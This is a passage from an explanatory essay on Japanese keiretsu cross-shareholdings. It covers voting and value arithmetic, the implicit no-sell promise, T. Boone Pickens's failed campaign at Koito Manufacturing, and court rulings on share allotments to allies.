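The choice between 46 and 61 percent makes little practical difference. A friendly block of 46 percent wins any ordinary vote at 60 percent turnout. To own half the company, a bidder would have to buy 93 percent of all the other shares, which is very unlikely to succeed because some of their owners would be slow, absent or unwilling to sell. If the block is 61 percent, a bidder cannot reach half as long as the friendly shareholders keep their shares.

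### Losing the vote but keeping the profits

In a closed circle of companies, a group that owns 55 percent of its members does not take 55 percent of their profits and leave outside shareholders with 45 percent.

Suppose that each of Iwai's twelve companies has operating assets worth 100, such as factories and land, and no debts. Each also owns 5 percent of the other eleven. All twelve companies are alike, so they have the same value, V. The stakes that each company owns in the others are worth 11 × 0.05V = 0.55V, which gives

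V = 100 + 0.55V, and so V = 100 ÷ (1 − 0.55) ≈ 222.

Each company is worth 222 on the stock market, although its operating assets are worth 100. The other 122 is the value of its shares in the other members. Outside shareholders own 45 percent of each company, a stake worth 100, so they have a claim on the full value of the operating assets, but the other members outvote them 55 to 45.

The same thing happens with dividends. If each company earns 10 from its operations and pays out everything it receives, it pays a dividend of 22.2. The other members get 12.2 of this and pay it out again, while outside shareholders keep the remaining 10.

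Because companies own each other's shares, the total value of the stock market includes some assets more than once. The twelve companies have a combined market value of about 2,667 but operating assets of 1,200, so the market value makes the group look more than twice as large as it is.

The group as a whole has no money of its own at stake, so outside shareholders also bear every loss. If the managers of one company waste 30 on a bad project, that company's outside shareholders lose only about 14. The other 16 falls on outside shareholders in the other eleven companies, whose shares lose value because their companies own part of the one that wasted the money. These shareholders have no direct vote in that company, and they can't outvote the managers who cast their own companies' votes there.

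The Sumitomo figures fit this model imperfectly, because Sumitomo Life passed its investment returns on to policyholders rather than to the other companies. If the other nineteen companies were equal in size, and the group held 29.2 percent of each, including 5.8 points held by Sumitomo Life, only the remaining 23.4 percent would circulate among them. A company with operating assets of 100 would then be worth about 131, of which Sumitomo Life's stake would be worth roughly 8 and the shares outside the group 92. Financially, the policyholders were in much the same position as outside shareholders, but the insurer's managers voted its shares.

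Outside shareholders keep the whole value only if the companies eventually pay it out to them. Without a majority, they can't insist on a higher dividend or stop managers from spending the profits on expansion. If investors expect managers to waste part of the money, the shares will trade for less than 100, however good the factories are.

In a 1988 survey that Iwai cites, managers each chose their three most important goals. Only 2.7 percent of the Japanese respondents chose capital gains for shareholders, compared with 63 percent of the Americans. The most popular goal in Japan was to increase the proportion of new products and operations, which 61 percent chose, compared with 11 percent in America. The Japanese answers are what one would expect from managers who did not fear their shareholders, but the survey can't separate the effect of shareholdings from that of lifetime employment or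 fast growth. Only 73 American companies replied, against 724 Japanese ones, and the goals managers reported may not match what they did.

Only three takeover bids occurred in Japan between 1971 and 1990. Iwai attributes this to the cross-shareholdings, but other scholars dispute whether the keiretsu mattered at all.

### The unwritten promise

This assumes that the friendly shareholders would refuse to sell. A raider might offer 20 or 30 percent above the market price, and no contract obliged them to turn the offer down.

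The economist Paul Sheard, in *Interlocking Shareholdings and Corporate Governance in Japan* (1994), described the arrangement as an implicit agreement. The shareholder would support the existing managers and would not sell to anyone hostile to them. If it needed to sell, perhaps because it was short of cash, it would first consult or at least notify the company, so that the company could find another friendly buyer. Toyota's chairman had asked the company's banks and insurers for such warning in the 1960s.

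A court would have had little to enforce, so keeping the promise had to be in the holder's interest. Erik Berglöf and Enrico Perotti, in *The Governance Structure of the Japanese Financial Keiretsu* (1994), argue that reciprocal holdings can create that interest. Managers deal with one another year after year, and each company's managers depend on votes that the others control. If Sumitomo Corporation sold its 2.2 percent of NEC to a raider, NEC could retaliate by selling its 3.7 percent of Sumitomo Corporation. The other members could also act together against managers who broke the promise.

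The managers who decided whether to sell had a personal reason to value the friendly votes, which protected their own jobs. A takeover premium would go to their company and ultimately to its shareholders. A manager could therefore turn down a price that the company's outside shareholders would have liked to accept. Those shareholders could seldom do anything about it, because the same kind of friendly block outvoted them.

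However, the stakes that companies held in each other as hostages often differed greatly in size. Sumitomo Bank held 5.0 percent of NEC, while NEC held 1.1 percent of the bank. Sumitomo Light Metals owned almost nothing in the other companies, so it could not have retaliated against any of them by selling. Sumitomo Life had no shares that the others could hold. Reciprocity explains a good deal about Sumitomo Corporation and NEC, but it does not explain many of the other stakes in the table.

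Trade between group companies can be part of the explanation. Ronald Gilson and Mark Roe argue in *Understanding the Japanese Keiretsu* (1993) that the groups' shareholdings have to be understood together with this trade. A supplier that builds special equipment for one customer depends on that customer's future orders. Shareholdings can make each side more confident that the other will continue the relationship, and a company that sold its partner's shares to a raider would put the business at risk. In *Cross-shareholding in the Japanese Keiretsu* (1998), Ramseyer offers a similar explanation for carmakers' stakes in their suppliers. He thinks the carmakers bought these stakes to protect investments that were worth little outside the relationship. Neither explanation requires the partner to own shares in return.

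Group membership also brought help in bad times. Schaede (2006), in *The Strategic Logic of Japanese Keiretsu, Main Banks and Cross-Shareholdings, Revisited*, compares membership to insurance. Members bought from one another even when the seller was in trouble or charged too much, and the group's financial companies guaranteed access to credit. Highly indebted companies with a permanent workforce had good reason to want such help. In the mid-1970s, large Japanese companies had debts of almost six times their equity, and a fall in sales could quickly threaten their survival.

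Weinstein argues that the insurers' reward was their customers' business. An industry body exempt from the Anti-Monopoly Law set uniform premiums for fire, motor and accident insurance. Customers often owned insurance agencies and could tell them which insurer to use. The agency's commission on motor insurance was about 18 percent of the premium. An insurer that sold a customer's shares to a raider could expect to lose that customer's policies.

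This evidence applies directly to Sumitomo Marine. Weinstein had no comparable figures for life insurance, but people in the industry told him to expect similar ones. Trading records also suggest that insurers rarely sold. They held 17 percent of all Japanese shares but accounted for 1 percent of purchases and sales. Foreigners held less than half as much but traded thirteen times as much.

### When keeping the shares pays

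These explanations have the same structure. A company that sells to a raider gains once, and it loses something every year afterwards. Let g be the gain, meaning the premium over the market price, and b the yearly benefit of remaining a trusted shareholder, after subtracting any cost of holding the shares. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of 1 yen received a year from now. If the group shuts out a seller for good from the following year, the seller loses

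δb + δ²b + δ³b + … = δb ÷ (1 − δ).

The holder does better to keep the shares as long as g is below this limit. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose b is 5 and δ is 0.9. The limit is then 0.9 × 5 ÷ 0.1 = 45. If the stake has a market value of 200, the holder rejects a 20 percent premium, worth 40, but accepts a 25 percent premium, worth 50.

The limit depends heavily on how much the holder cares about the future. With the same yearly benefit, the limit is 95 if δ is 0.95 but only 20 if δ is 0.8. A company that badly needs cash this year behaves as if its δ were low, which may be why the unwritten agreement allowed a sale after consultation.

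The limit also depends on how soon the other companies discover the sale. If the holder could sell and keep the benefits of membership for two extra years before anybody found out, the limit would fall from 45 to about 36, and the holder would accept the 20 percent premium it had previously turned down.

The calculation so far assumes that the group will survive. If a holder thinks that the other members are about to sell, it expects to lose the yearly benefit whatever it does, so even a small premium is worth taking. Members' expectations about whether the friendly block will hold can therefore keep it together or break it up, much as in a run on a bank. A block with a small majority is especially vulnerable. In Iwai's group of twelve, a single company that sold its 5 percent stake would reduce the friendly block from 55 to 50 percent. At a company where friendly holders own 61 percent,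 holders with more than a tenth of all the shares would have to sell to end the majority. This may be one reason managers looked for more friendly shareholders than a bare majority required.

The yearly benefit, b, shrank in the 1990s. Okabe attributes that decade's sales of cross-held shares to their poor returns and to companies' greater awareness of the risk of owning them, both of which reduce b. Non-financial companies began selling in the mid-1990s, and bank shares were prominent among their sales. The banks followed in about 1997 and 1998. By 1999 reciprocal holdings had fallen from 17 or 18 percent of the market to 10.5 percent. Schaede adds that large companies had come to depend less on bank loans and that weakened banks could no longer promise to rescue them. In 1997 Fuji Bank announced that it could not afford to save Yamaichi Securities.

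Members sold at ordinary market prices, without raiders having to outbid the groups, once the shares cost them more to keep than the relationship was worth. In the calculation, this means b had fallen to zero or below.

One-way stakes lasted better than reciprocal ones. Franks, Mayer and colleagues find in *The case for management managing ownership* that as cross-shareholdings shrank, companies replaced them with one-way strategic holdings in business partners. As a result, companies have held a steady share of just over 20 percent of the stock market since the beginning of the century. If companies had kept their shares mainly for fear that their partners would sell in return, their combined holdings should have fallen along with the reciprocal stakes. They did not, which suggests that trade was the more durable reason to own a partner's shares, at least for non-financial companies.

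## Koito Manufacturing against T. Boone Pickens, 1989 to 1991

In March 1989 the Texan oilman T. Boone Pickens bought a fifth of Koito Manufacturing, a Japanese maker of car headlamps, and became its largest shareholder. Over the next two years he raised his stake to 26 percent, sued Koito twice and attended two annual meetings, but he never got a seat on the board. Koito belonged to Toyota's vertical keiretsu, and Toyota owned 19 percent of its shares and bought about half of its output.

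### How Pickens got the shares

Pickens was famous in America for buying large stakes in oil companies, including Gulf, Phillips and Unocal. He had never taken over a company, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pickens Becomes the Lee Iacocca of Natural Gas*, but his firm Mesa had made an estimated $1 billion by selling shares whose prices his raids had pushed up.

Pickens acquired his Koito shares from Kitaro Watanabe, a Tokyo car importer and property speculator. In *T. Boone Pickens*, a 1991 newspaper article, Pickens recalled that Watanabe had come to Texas in early 1989 and offered him the stake. He said Watanabe had bought it from the company's founding family, the Koitos, who were reportedly frustrated that Toyota had come to control their business.

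The Los Angeles Times' *Pickens, Rejected by Koito Directors, Blasts 'Japan Inc.'* reports that Boone Co., Pickens's private investment firm, paid ¥3,375 each for 32.4 million shares, or $840 million for 20.2 percent of the company. This was a large discount, about a third below Koito's closing price of ¥5,100 on 30 March, shortly before the purchase became public. The share price may have risen after the two men agreed terms, and such a big block is hard to sell, but one might also expect a low price if Watanabe had kept an interest in the shares.

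Koito at first refused to register the transfer and asked the Ministry of Finance to investigate Boone Co.'s paperwork. The ministry declined, and Koito relented in April. One of its vice presidents said he hoped Boone Co. would become a "stable shareholder", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pickens Denies Deal in Japan Is a Hostile Move*. Pickens said he was a long-term investor and that Koito should export more and expand beyond the car industry.

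The company's spokesman said that institutions, banks and companies close to Koito or Toyota owned 62 percent of Koito's shares. "We can rely on them," he said, according to *Close-Knit Japanese Firms Frown on Takeovers*, a Reuters report in the Los Angeles Times. Toyota said it had no plan to sell its stake to Pickens. That stake was smaller than his, so Koito's managers also needed the support of the other stable shareholders, who held about 43 percent.

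### What he asked for

Pickens asked for three of the twenty seats on Koito's board, the number he said Toyota had. He could also point to a smaller shareholder, the electronics company Matsushita, which had a director with only 5 percent of the shares.

Koito denied that Toyota had any seats on its board. Three of its directors had worked for Toyota, including its president, Takao Matsuura, who had spent 28 years there. Koito said that the three had retired from the carmaker before joining and were now "pure Koito men". Pickens later put the number of Toyota directors at four. Matsushita had held its seat for most of the thirty years since it signed a technical agreement with Koito, so the seat was not a new concession. In both cases the directors came from companies that did business with Koito, and Pickens had no business to offer it.

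Recio, in *Shareholders' Rights in Japan*, a law-journal article from 1992, gives the fullest account of the dispute and of Pickens's other demands.

| Demand | Result |
|---|---|
| Three board seats in 1989, four in 1990 | Koito refused, and both annual meetings voted against him |
| Access to tax returns and unpublished accounts | He lost one lawsuit and abandoned another |
| A higher dividend | The 1990 meeting voted against it |
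| A ban on greenmail in Koito's articles | The 1990 meeting voted against it |
| A policy of fuller disclosure | The 1990 meeting voted against it |

Pickens had also asked to send a representative to a board meeting in November 1989 to argue for the higher dividend. Koito replied that its board meetings were closed to shareholders "regardless of their nationality", as the Los Angeles Times' *Koito Snubs Pickens* (1989) reported.

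By law, a shareholder with more than 10 percent of a company could inspect its books and documents without a vote, but managers could refuse if the inspection would hinder the business or harm the shareholders' common interest. In June 1989 the Tokyo District Court ruled that the right did not cover tax returns.

The second suit, which Pickens filed in January 1990, mattered more because it concerned the details of Koito's dealings with customers, including Toyota. Friendly shareholders could defeat his proposals, but Koito's books stayed closed because the law was vague. Recio thought that a ruling for Koito would have left shareholders with virtually no right to see unpublished documents. The court never ruled on the question because Pickens asked it to postpone the hearing indefinitely, which Recio describes as a discreet way of dropping a case in Japan.

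### The annual meeting of 1989

Koito held its annual meeting on 29 June 1989. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pickens Girds for Showdown With Japanese Company*, shareholders had to own shares for six months before submitting a proposal in advance, so Pickens asked for the board seats from the floor. He told the meeting that Japanese investors could buy freely in the United States while Japan excluded him. He also objected to the expensive American advisers Koito had hired to deal with him, saying, "After all, I am paying 20% of the bill."

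Five sokaiya, the professional troublemakers who had also been involved in the Yowa raid, took up Pickens's theme of shareholder democracy. They criticised Koito's dividend and complained that its employees had not said good morning to arriving shareholders, but they did not vote with him. The Los Angeles Times' *Denied Seat, Pickens Asks If It’s Because He’s ‘Not Japanese’* (1989) reported that, of about 200 people present, only Pickens raised his hand for his motion. The shareholders present included loyal Koito employees, so the show of hands is poor evidence of what independent shareholders thought.

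Afterwards a reporter asked Matsuura whether he still considered Pickens a greenmailer. Matsuura called it a difficult question and said that Pickens had asked "only very appropriate questions". Koito later repeated the accusation.

### The vote in 1990

In September 1989 Pickens announced that he was buying another 10 million shares from Watanabe's group, Azabu, which would raise his stake to about 26.4 percent. Koito replied that the larger stake did not entitle him to a board seat, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Koito Refuses to Give Pickens Board Seat Despite Increased Stake*. After the purchase, Pickens and the shareholders friendly to Koito would own about 88 percent of the company between them. Koito warned that the purchase could threaten its position on the Tokyo Stock Exchange, presumably because so few shares would be left for the public to trade.

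Before the next annual meeting, Pickens placed advertisements in Japanese newspapers and sent a videotape to more than 4,000 Koito shareholders. He and Koito reportedly spent more than $1.5 million each. Both sides collected proxies, which authorised them to vote for shareholders who did not attend. The Los Angeles Times' *Koito Says Pickens Will Lose Bid for Board Seats* gives the totals on the eve of the meeting. If these are numbers of shares, as seems likely, the votes stood as follows.

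| Votes | Percent of all shares |
|---|---|
| Proxies for management | 61.1 |
| Pickens's own shares | 26.4 |
| Proxies for Pickens | 1.4 |
| Everyone else | 11.1 |

Management's total was close to the 62 percent that Koito had claimed as friendly a year earlier. Some of it may have come from small shareholders, but the friendly block had evidently stayed with management through a year of publicity and a much larger hostile stake.

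Pickens could not have won a majority. Even if every shareholder who had not given management a proxy had voted for him, he would have had 38.9 percent. His proposed ban on greenmail was even further from passing, because changing the articles required two-thirds of the votes cast.

Pickens nonetheless claimed that more than 57 percent of Koito's small, individual shareholders outside the keiretsu had sent him their proxies. Koito's side said he had won over less than 2 percent of the shareholders other than himself. Both statements can be true if he was counting only the small shareholders who replied. He reported proxies for 1.4 percent of the shares, and if those were 57 percent of the replies, the replies covered only about 2.5 percent of the company. If he meant 57 percent of all the shares outside the friendly block and his own, he would have had about 7 percent, five times what he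 reported.

Cumulative voting would have put Pickens on the board. Under that rule, each share carries as many votes as there are seats, and its owner can give them all to one candidate. A shareholder with more than k/(n + 1) of the votes is then sure of k seats out of n. On a board of twenty, more than 5/21 of the votes, or 23.8 percent, guarantees five seats. Pickens owned more than that, so he could have elected five directors however the friendly shareholders voted. But Japanese companies could opt out of cumulative voting, as could companies in most American states, and without it the majority fills every seat.

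Analysts had speculated in April 1989 about what Pickens could do with a third of the shares. Reuters described this as a veto over major board decisions, but it would have applied only to shareholder decisions that needed two-thirds of the votes cast. Because only votes cast counted, he needed somewhat less than a third of all the shares. If management voted its 61.1 percent and nobody else voted, he would have needed a little over 30.5 percent. Including proxies, he had 27.8 percent, less than 3 points short.

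Analysts thought a veto would mainly help Pickens press Toyota, which had about $20 billion in liquid assets, to buy him out at a high price. It would not have given him a board seat, a dividend or access to the accounts, and Koito could have avoided it by not proposing anything that needed a two-thirds vote.

The meeting, on 28 June 1990, lasted five hours. Pickens brought about fifty other American shareholders, and sokaiya shouted anti-American and sexist insults at them. Lockett (2026) recalls in *Pushy investors prime Japan Inc for new phase* that Pickens walked out. Pickens blamed Matsuura for letting the meeting get out of control. He also complained that management had let the president of Koito's labour union speak against Boone Co. during question time.

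Koito's representatives replied that they had agreed the procedure with Pickens's lawyers beforehand and had not given the hecklers microphones. They also said that Watanabe had given the sokaiya their shares and that the sokaiya were there to embarrass Koito into paying greenmail. A Japanese newsletter had reported in 1989 that Watanabe put 1,000 shares in the name of each of fifteen sokaiya and right-wing activists. However, the sokaiya spoke in support of Pickens in 1989 and abused him in 1990, so it is hard to say whom they were working for, if anyone. They made the 1990 meeting unpleasant, but management had already won the vote before it began.

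### Toyota as customer and shareholder

Pickens's main complaint was that Toyota used its influence to buy lamps too cheaply. He called the savings "hidden dividends" because Toyota was the only shareholder that received them.

Suppose Koito cuts its prices and Toyota saves ¥100. Leaving tax aside, Koito earns ¥100 less. Toyota bears ¥19 of that loss through its 19 percent stake, so it gains ¥81 overall. Pickens, with 26 percent, bears ¥26 and gets nothing in return. A bank with 5 percent bears ¥5 but may earn that back in business with Toyota. A customer that owns a small part of its supplier therefore has good reason to prefer low prices to high dividends, and some of the other friendly shareholders may have reason to agree.

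Recio reports that most analysts believed Toyota did receive favourable prices, but adds that Koito could have defended them. If a supplier charges less for its parts, the carmaker can sell more cars at lower prices, which may increase the two companies' total profit. The supplier could then take its share in other ways, such as steady orders or help in a crisis. This is plausible, but it does not show that Koito's outside shareholders got a fair part of the gain. To check, they would have needed the records that Pickens sued for. Koito did not use this argument. One of its executives told the 1990 meeting that lamps for Toyota were not particularly less profitable than those for other customers.

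Toyota's orders, which made up about half of Koito's sales, also protected Koito in a way that did not depend on votes. Someone who bought 51 percent of Koito could have replaced the board, but if Toyota then took its orders elsewhere, the new owner would have paid a high price for a much weaker business. Pickens (1990), in *Pickens vs. Japan, Inc*, described the fear of losing such orders as the main way a keiretsu kept its suppliers obedient.

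Pickens cited a Japanese parts maker who testified to Congress from behind a screen. The man said that one customer gradually became his largest, sent in quality inspectors, then auditors and finally directors, and came to set his profit margins. He said he could not leave because nobody else would buy from him. Pickens had chosen a witness who suited his case, and nobody could check the anonymous story, but a company that sells half its output to one customer has similar reasons for caution.

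Pickens expected Koito's profit to rise sharply once it charged Toyota more, but his plan had a serious weakness because it required Toyota to keep buying. Toyota's threat to stop buying had limits too, since it would have had to replace a very large supply of lamps. An owner who wanted to renegotiate prices might therefore have had some bargaining power, but Pickens could not start the negotiation without first overcoming the shareholders friendly to management.

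The vertical keiretsu therefore helped protect Koito's managers from losing a shareholder vote and also deterred anyone who might win one. The deterrent does not require Koito to own any shares in Toyota, which fits Ramseyer's explanation of why carmakers hold stakes in their suppliers.

### Was it greenmail?

Koito had good reasons to be suspicious. It said that Watanabe had twice asked it to buy him out at a premium. In May 1989 one of his companies had to hand Koito nearly $9 million in trading profits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Japanese Firm Gives Up Trading Profits*. The law required anyone who owned more than 10 percent of a company to give up any profit made by buying and selling its shares within six months.

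The investment also made little sense as a source of dividends. Koito had earned about $55 million in the year to March 1988. If it had paid all of this to shareholders, Boone Co. would have received $11 million for its 20.2 percent stake, or 1.3 percent of the $840 million it had reportedly paid. Koito's managers made a similar argument at the 1990 meeting.

If Koito had charged Toyota 10 percent more and kept all its orders, it would have earned roughly $40 million more before tax. The dividend would still have been small compared with the purchase price of Pickens's shares, but the shares might have risen a good deal, so his stated plan made some sense. However, he would have had to sell to collect the gain, and in 1989 he insisted that his shares were not for sale.

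What hurt Pickens most was his refusal at the 1989 meeting to say how he had paid for the shares or whether he could sell them back to Watanabe. Analysts in Tokyo pointed out that an agreement to sell them back would let him profit if the price rose and protect him if it fell. A 1990 law required anyone with more than 5 percent of a listed company to report the purpose of the holding, and a lawyer on Koito's side told Recio that this forced Pickens to disclose an agreement with Watanabe. The Los Angeles Times later reported that Watanabe had financed the purchase. According to The Shashi's *Answering Boone Pickens*, Pickens never paid for the shares at all and Watanabe held them as collateral. This stronger claim needs better support, because The Shashi's account of the Yowa buyout was unreliable.

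Pickens always denied that he wanted greenmail. He told the US Senate in 1991 that he had never asked for it and that Koito had never offered it. He also pointed to his proposed ban on greenmail, which Koito dismissed as camouflage. There is no public evidence that he demanded it. But Watanabe probably kept much of the financial risk and had tried to sell to Koito before, so Koito could reasonably treat the two men as partners.

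Neither Koito nor Toyota bought Pickens's shares. Koito's spokesman said the company would not buy them even if Pickens offered them at a loss. Toyota was reportedly still bitter about having paid off speculators who bought into Toyota Automatic Loom Works, the company it grew out of. The Mitsubishi companies had paid for Yowa's shares in 1952 because they had not secured enough of them beforehand. Koito's managers could wait because friendly shareholders already held a majority.

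### Would another owner have done better?

Recio thinks the greenmail charge was a convenient pretext, even if it was true. He argues that Koito would have refused information, dividends and board seats to any outside minority shareholder. He cites some cash-rich Japanese companies that had begun to reject directors nominated by their banks, although the banks were neither greenmailers nor newcomers. The comparison is loose because those companies had repaid their loans and were weakening an existing business tie, while Pickens had never had a business tie to Koito.

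The votes are better evidence, because a pension fund with a spotless reputation and the same 26.4 percent would also have needed the friendly shareholders' support to reach 40 percent. Koito's managers could therefore ignore outside shareholders in general, whatever they thought of Pickens. It is harder to judge whether they would have ignored a more respectable owner. They might have offered a pension fund a meeting, a somewhat higher dividend or even a board seat, but the votes would not have forced them to.

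Pickens also failed to win over most uncommitted shareholders. About 12.5 percent of the shares belonged neither to him nor to holders who had given management their proxies, and he collected only 1.4 percent. Some of these shareholders may have distrusted him, and many probably did not bother to reply. Either way, small investors were not in obvious revolt against Koito's managers.

Nationality seems to have mattered less than Pickens suggested. Koito had also turned away Watanabe, who was Japanese. Matsuura attributed the dispute to a difference in philosophy, saying that Pickens put shareholders first while Koito also considered its employees, customers and local communities.

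Recio adds that American companies had not invited Pickens onto their boards either, and that 29 American states had laws against takeovers by mid-1988. His conclusion that the keiretsu was not the real problem is too hasty. Pickens often lost his fights in America too, but a bid there could tempt other investors, and the rising share price let him sell at a profit. At Koito, more than 60 percent of the shares were not for sale at any price he was likely to offer. This friendly block removed the chance of a successful raid and much of the reward for an unsuccessful one.

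### Withdrawal and the complaints in Washington

In April 1991 an aide said that Pickens was thinking of selling his stake, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Pickens Ponders Selling Koito Stake* (1991). He soon confirmed that he would sell the shares back to their former owner. "OK, Toyota; OK, Koito; I give up," he wrote. He said he would make no profit, and he apparently made no loss, as one would expect if Watanabe had carried the risk from the start.

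By then the dispute had become part of a larger argument about trade. In 1989 the United States and Japan began the Structural Impediments Initiative, a series of talks about features of their economies that obstructed trade. Pickens wrote that President Bush and Prime Minister Kaifu had discussed the Koito affair and that it had also come up in the talks.

The two governments' joint report is dated 28 June 1990, the day of Koito's second meeting with Pickens. Japan agreed in the report to re-examine its company law with a view to strengthening shareholders' rights. The report also called for companies to disclose more about their dealings with related firms and major customers, which was close to what Pickens was seeking in court. It said that Japan's Fair Trade Commission could order a company to sell shares it used to enforce a cartel or a boycott if no other remedy would work.

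Recio thinks Pickens missed an opportunity to nominate directors from companies that wanted to trade with Koito and then present a refusal as discrimination against Toyota's competitors. But Pickens never attended another annual meeting, so he had little chance to try this.

Pickens had more success as a witness. In October 1991 he told the Senate Finance Committee that this was his fifth appearance before Congress to talk about Japan. In the committee's record of the hearing, *Japan's Keiretsu System* (1992), senators readily connected his experience with America's trade deficit with Japan, which had been $41 billion in 1990. The chairman, Lloyd Bentsen, said that keiretsu limited the rights of small shareholders and, more importantly, made it hard for foreign firms to sell in Japan. Senator Carl Levin said the clearest possible proof of interlocking ownership was that corporations held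 70 percent of Japanese shares, although that figure also included one-way holdings.

The investor's complaint and the exporters' complaint did not fit together well. Pickens said that Koito sold its lamps to Toyota too cheaply. Levin cited a survey by the two governments in which comparable car parts cost on average 340 percent more in Japan than in the United States. Both could be true if carmakers bought cheaply from their suppliers and motorists paid high prices for spare parts. But making Koito charge Toyota more would not have helped an American parts maker unless Toyota was also willing to change suppliers. Matsuura had objected in January 1990, after Pickens took his case to Congress, that trade friction and Koito's shareholding policies were "two different problems".

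Pickens wanted Congress to have the keiretsu dismantled under American antitrust law. He had already taken his case to the Federal Trade Commission, which took some depositions but, in his opinion, did not pursue it aggressively. He told senators that he had spent between $50,000 and $100,000 on legal fees and had barely begun.

Bentsen asked Pickens whether the fall in the Japanese stock market was making financial institutions more willing to sell their traditional holdings. Pickens did not think so. He expected small investors to lose confidence and leave the market, and cross-ownership to become "more pronounced than it has been in the past", but the banks were selling their holdings within a few years.

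## Issuing shares to allies during a takeover fight: Chujitsuya and Inageya in 1989, Hokuetsu Paper in 2006

Koito already had a friendly majority when Pickens arrived. Managers without one sometimes tried to build a friendly block after a raider had appeared, by issuing new shares to an ally. In such a sale, called a third-party share allotment, the company chooses the buyer instead of offering the shares to all its shareholders. The supermarket chains Chujitsuya and Inageya tried this in 1989, but a court stopped them. When Hokuetsu Paper Mills did it in 2006, nobody sued and the bidder gave up.

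### Shuwa's stakes in the two supermarkets

Van Schaik's *M&A in Japan* reports that the property company Shuwa bought shares in several retailers in the 1980s, including 24 percent of the department store Isetan. By 1989 Shuwa owned 33.34 percent of Chujitsuya and 21.44 percent of Inageya, according to Matsunaka's *主要目的ルールの検討* (松中, 2008), a study of how Japanese courts have judged share issues. Shuwa proposed that both chains merge with another supermarket company, and both refused.

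Several months later the two chains began to discuss a business alliance. They agreed that each would issue the other new shares equal to 19.5 percent of the issuer's total shares. If that total includes the new shares, Shuwa's stake would have fallen to 27 percent of Chujitsuya and 17 percent of Inageya. If it doesn't, the stakes would have fallen to 28 and 18 percent.

The change mattered most at Chujitsuya. Before the issue, Shuwa held just over a third of the shares and could veto any decision that needed two-thirds of the votes cast. Afterward, it could do this only if the owners of at least 16 to 20 percent of the shares did not vote.

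Shuwa asked the Tokyo District Court to stop both share issues, arguing that they were grossly unfair and that the price was too low. Since 1966 a board had been able to allot shares to an ally without shareholder approval, unless the price was especially favourable to the buyer. Such a price required a two-thirds shareholder vote, which Shuwa could have blocked at Chujitsuya.

### How a mutual issue dilutes a raider

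Suppose companies A and B each have operating assets worth ¥100,000 and 1,000 shares trading at ¥100. A raider owns 330 shares in A. Each company then issues 250 new shares to the other at ¥100. Each pays the other ¥25,000, so neither has any more cash than before.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total shares in A | 1,000 | 1,250 |
| Raider's share of the votes | 33% | 26.4% |
| B's share of the votes | none | 20% |
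| Extra shares the raider needs for a majority | 171 | 296 |
| Portion of the other 670 old shares this represents | 26% | 44% |
| Value of the raider's shares | ¥33,000 | ¥33,000 |

The raider's shares keep their value because A and B now each own a fifth of the other. Each company is worth ¥125,000, or ¥100 for each of its 1,250 shares. The raider now holds a smaller share of the votes but has lost no money, much like the outside shareholders in Iwai's group of twelve companies.

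When the two sides of the swap are equal, the issue price doesn't affect this result. Even if both companies charged ¥1 a share, the payments would cancel and the same votes would change hands. But a low price makes the swap easier, because each company needs less cash to begin it. If the two sides are unequal, a low price can also move wealth from one company's shareholders to the other's.

Now suppose that an independent company buys the 250 new shares in A for ¥25,000 and A builds a factory with the money. The raider's share of the votes falls by the same amount, but A has a quarter more assets, and the board can plausibly say that it issued the shares to fund the factory.

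### Why the court stopped the issues

The court ruled for Shuwa on 25 July 1989. It accepted that directors are generally free to choose who buys new shares, and that an issue is not unfair merely because it reduces a shareholder's stake. But it applied a stricter rule when control of the company was in dispute and the board allotted enough shares to seriously affect existing stakes.

Such an issue was unfair if its main purpose was to reduce a particular shareholder's stake and keep the managers in control. Even if it was not, the issue was unfair if the board knew that it would greatly reduce a particular shareholder's stake and had no reasonable justification.

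The two chains failed on both grounds. They had developed their alliance in response to Shuwa, and they had not shown that it required such large shareholdings. Each company would spend most of the money it raised on the other's new shares, and their plans for the rest were unclear. They also had not shown that Shuwa's involvement would immediately and seriously harm their businesses.

The managers lost the case, but Shuwa did not take over either chain. Van Schaik reports that Shuwa later sold its Chujitsuya shares to Daiei and its Inageya shares to Aeon. Both buyers were large retailers, so each chain ended up with a competitor as a major shareholder.

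### The main-purpose test

The first part of the court's reasoning applied the main-purpose test, which Japanese judges had used since the 1970s to compare boards' motives. Under this test, a court stops a share issue if the improper reasons for it, such as keeping managers in office, outweigh the proper ones, such as raising money.

A branch of the Osaka District Court explained the compromise in 1973. If any improper motive were enough to stop an issue, a company with a control dispute could sell new shares only to all its shareholders in proportion to their holdings. But the right to object would be worthless if a board could save an issue by showing any proper motive, because boards would always have one to offer.

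In practice the test strongly favoured managers. A company with a believable use for the money usually won, and when the motives looked evenly balanced, courts let the share issue go ahead. They seldom asked whether the money had to come from that particular ally. Matsunaka describes the following cases, among others.

| Company and year | Raider's stake before and after (%) | Stated use of the money | Result |
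|---|---|---|---|
| Daiichi Boseki, 1973 | 11.5 → 8.5 | Moving a factory | Allowed |
| Takuma, 1987 | 32 → 29.9 | Investment and a stronger balance sheet | Allowed |
| Chujitsuya, July 1989 | 33.3 → 27 or 28 | Mostly buying Inageya's shares | Stopped |
| Inageya, July 1989 | 21.4 → 17 or 18 | Mostly buying Chujitsuya's shares | Stopped |
| Miyairi Valve, September 1989 | 47 → 40 | Equipment and an acquisition | Allowed |

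The amount of dilution does not explain these results. Six weeks after the Shuwa decision, the same Tokyo court allowed Miyairi Valve's second share issue in about eight months, which cut the raider's stake by more percentage points than either supermarket's issue would have.

In an earlier case, a company needed little justification for issuing shares. In the 1960s a shareholder bought about a quarter of the Kobayashi department store, enough to demand cumulative voting, the rule that would have put Pickens on Koito's board. The managers obstructed him and then issued shares to someone else. In 1967 a court in Niigata accepted that they wanted to keep him out, but allowed the issue because the store needed money for air conditioning and other purposes.

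The Shuwa decision was the first lasting injunction against such an allotment since boards gained the power to make them on their own in 1966. The Osaka branch court had granted one in 1972 but cancelled it a year later. A court had last stopped a listed company from issuing shares this way in 1958, when a sugar refiner tried to fend off Hideki Yokoi, who had raided Shirokiya.

Matsunaka thinks the two supermarkets would probably have lost under the older cases too, since they clearly did not need the money. He also suggests that judges may have considered who the raider was. Takuma's raider was a well-known speculator, and the court in the Daiichi Boseki case mentioned that the buyers included sokaiya. Shuwa was an ordinary company with a merger proposal, although van Schaik lists its purchases under greenmail. The decision therefore clearly discouraged share swaps, but did much less to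 discourage selling shares to an ally for real money.

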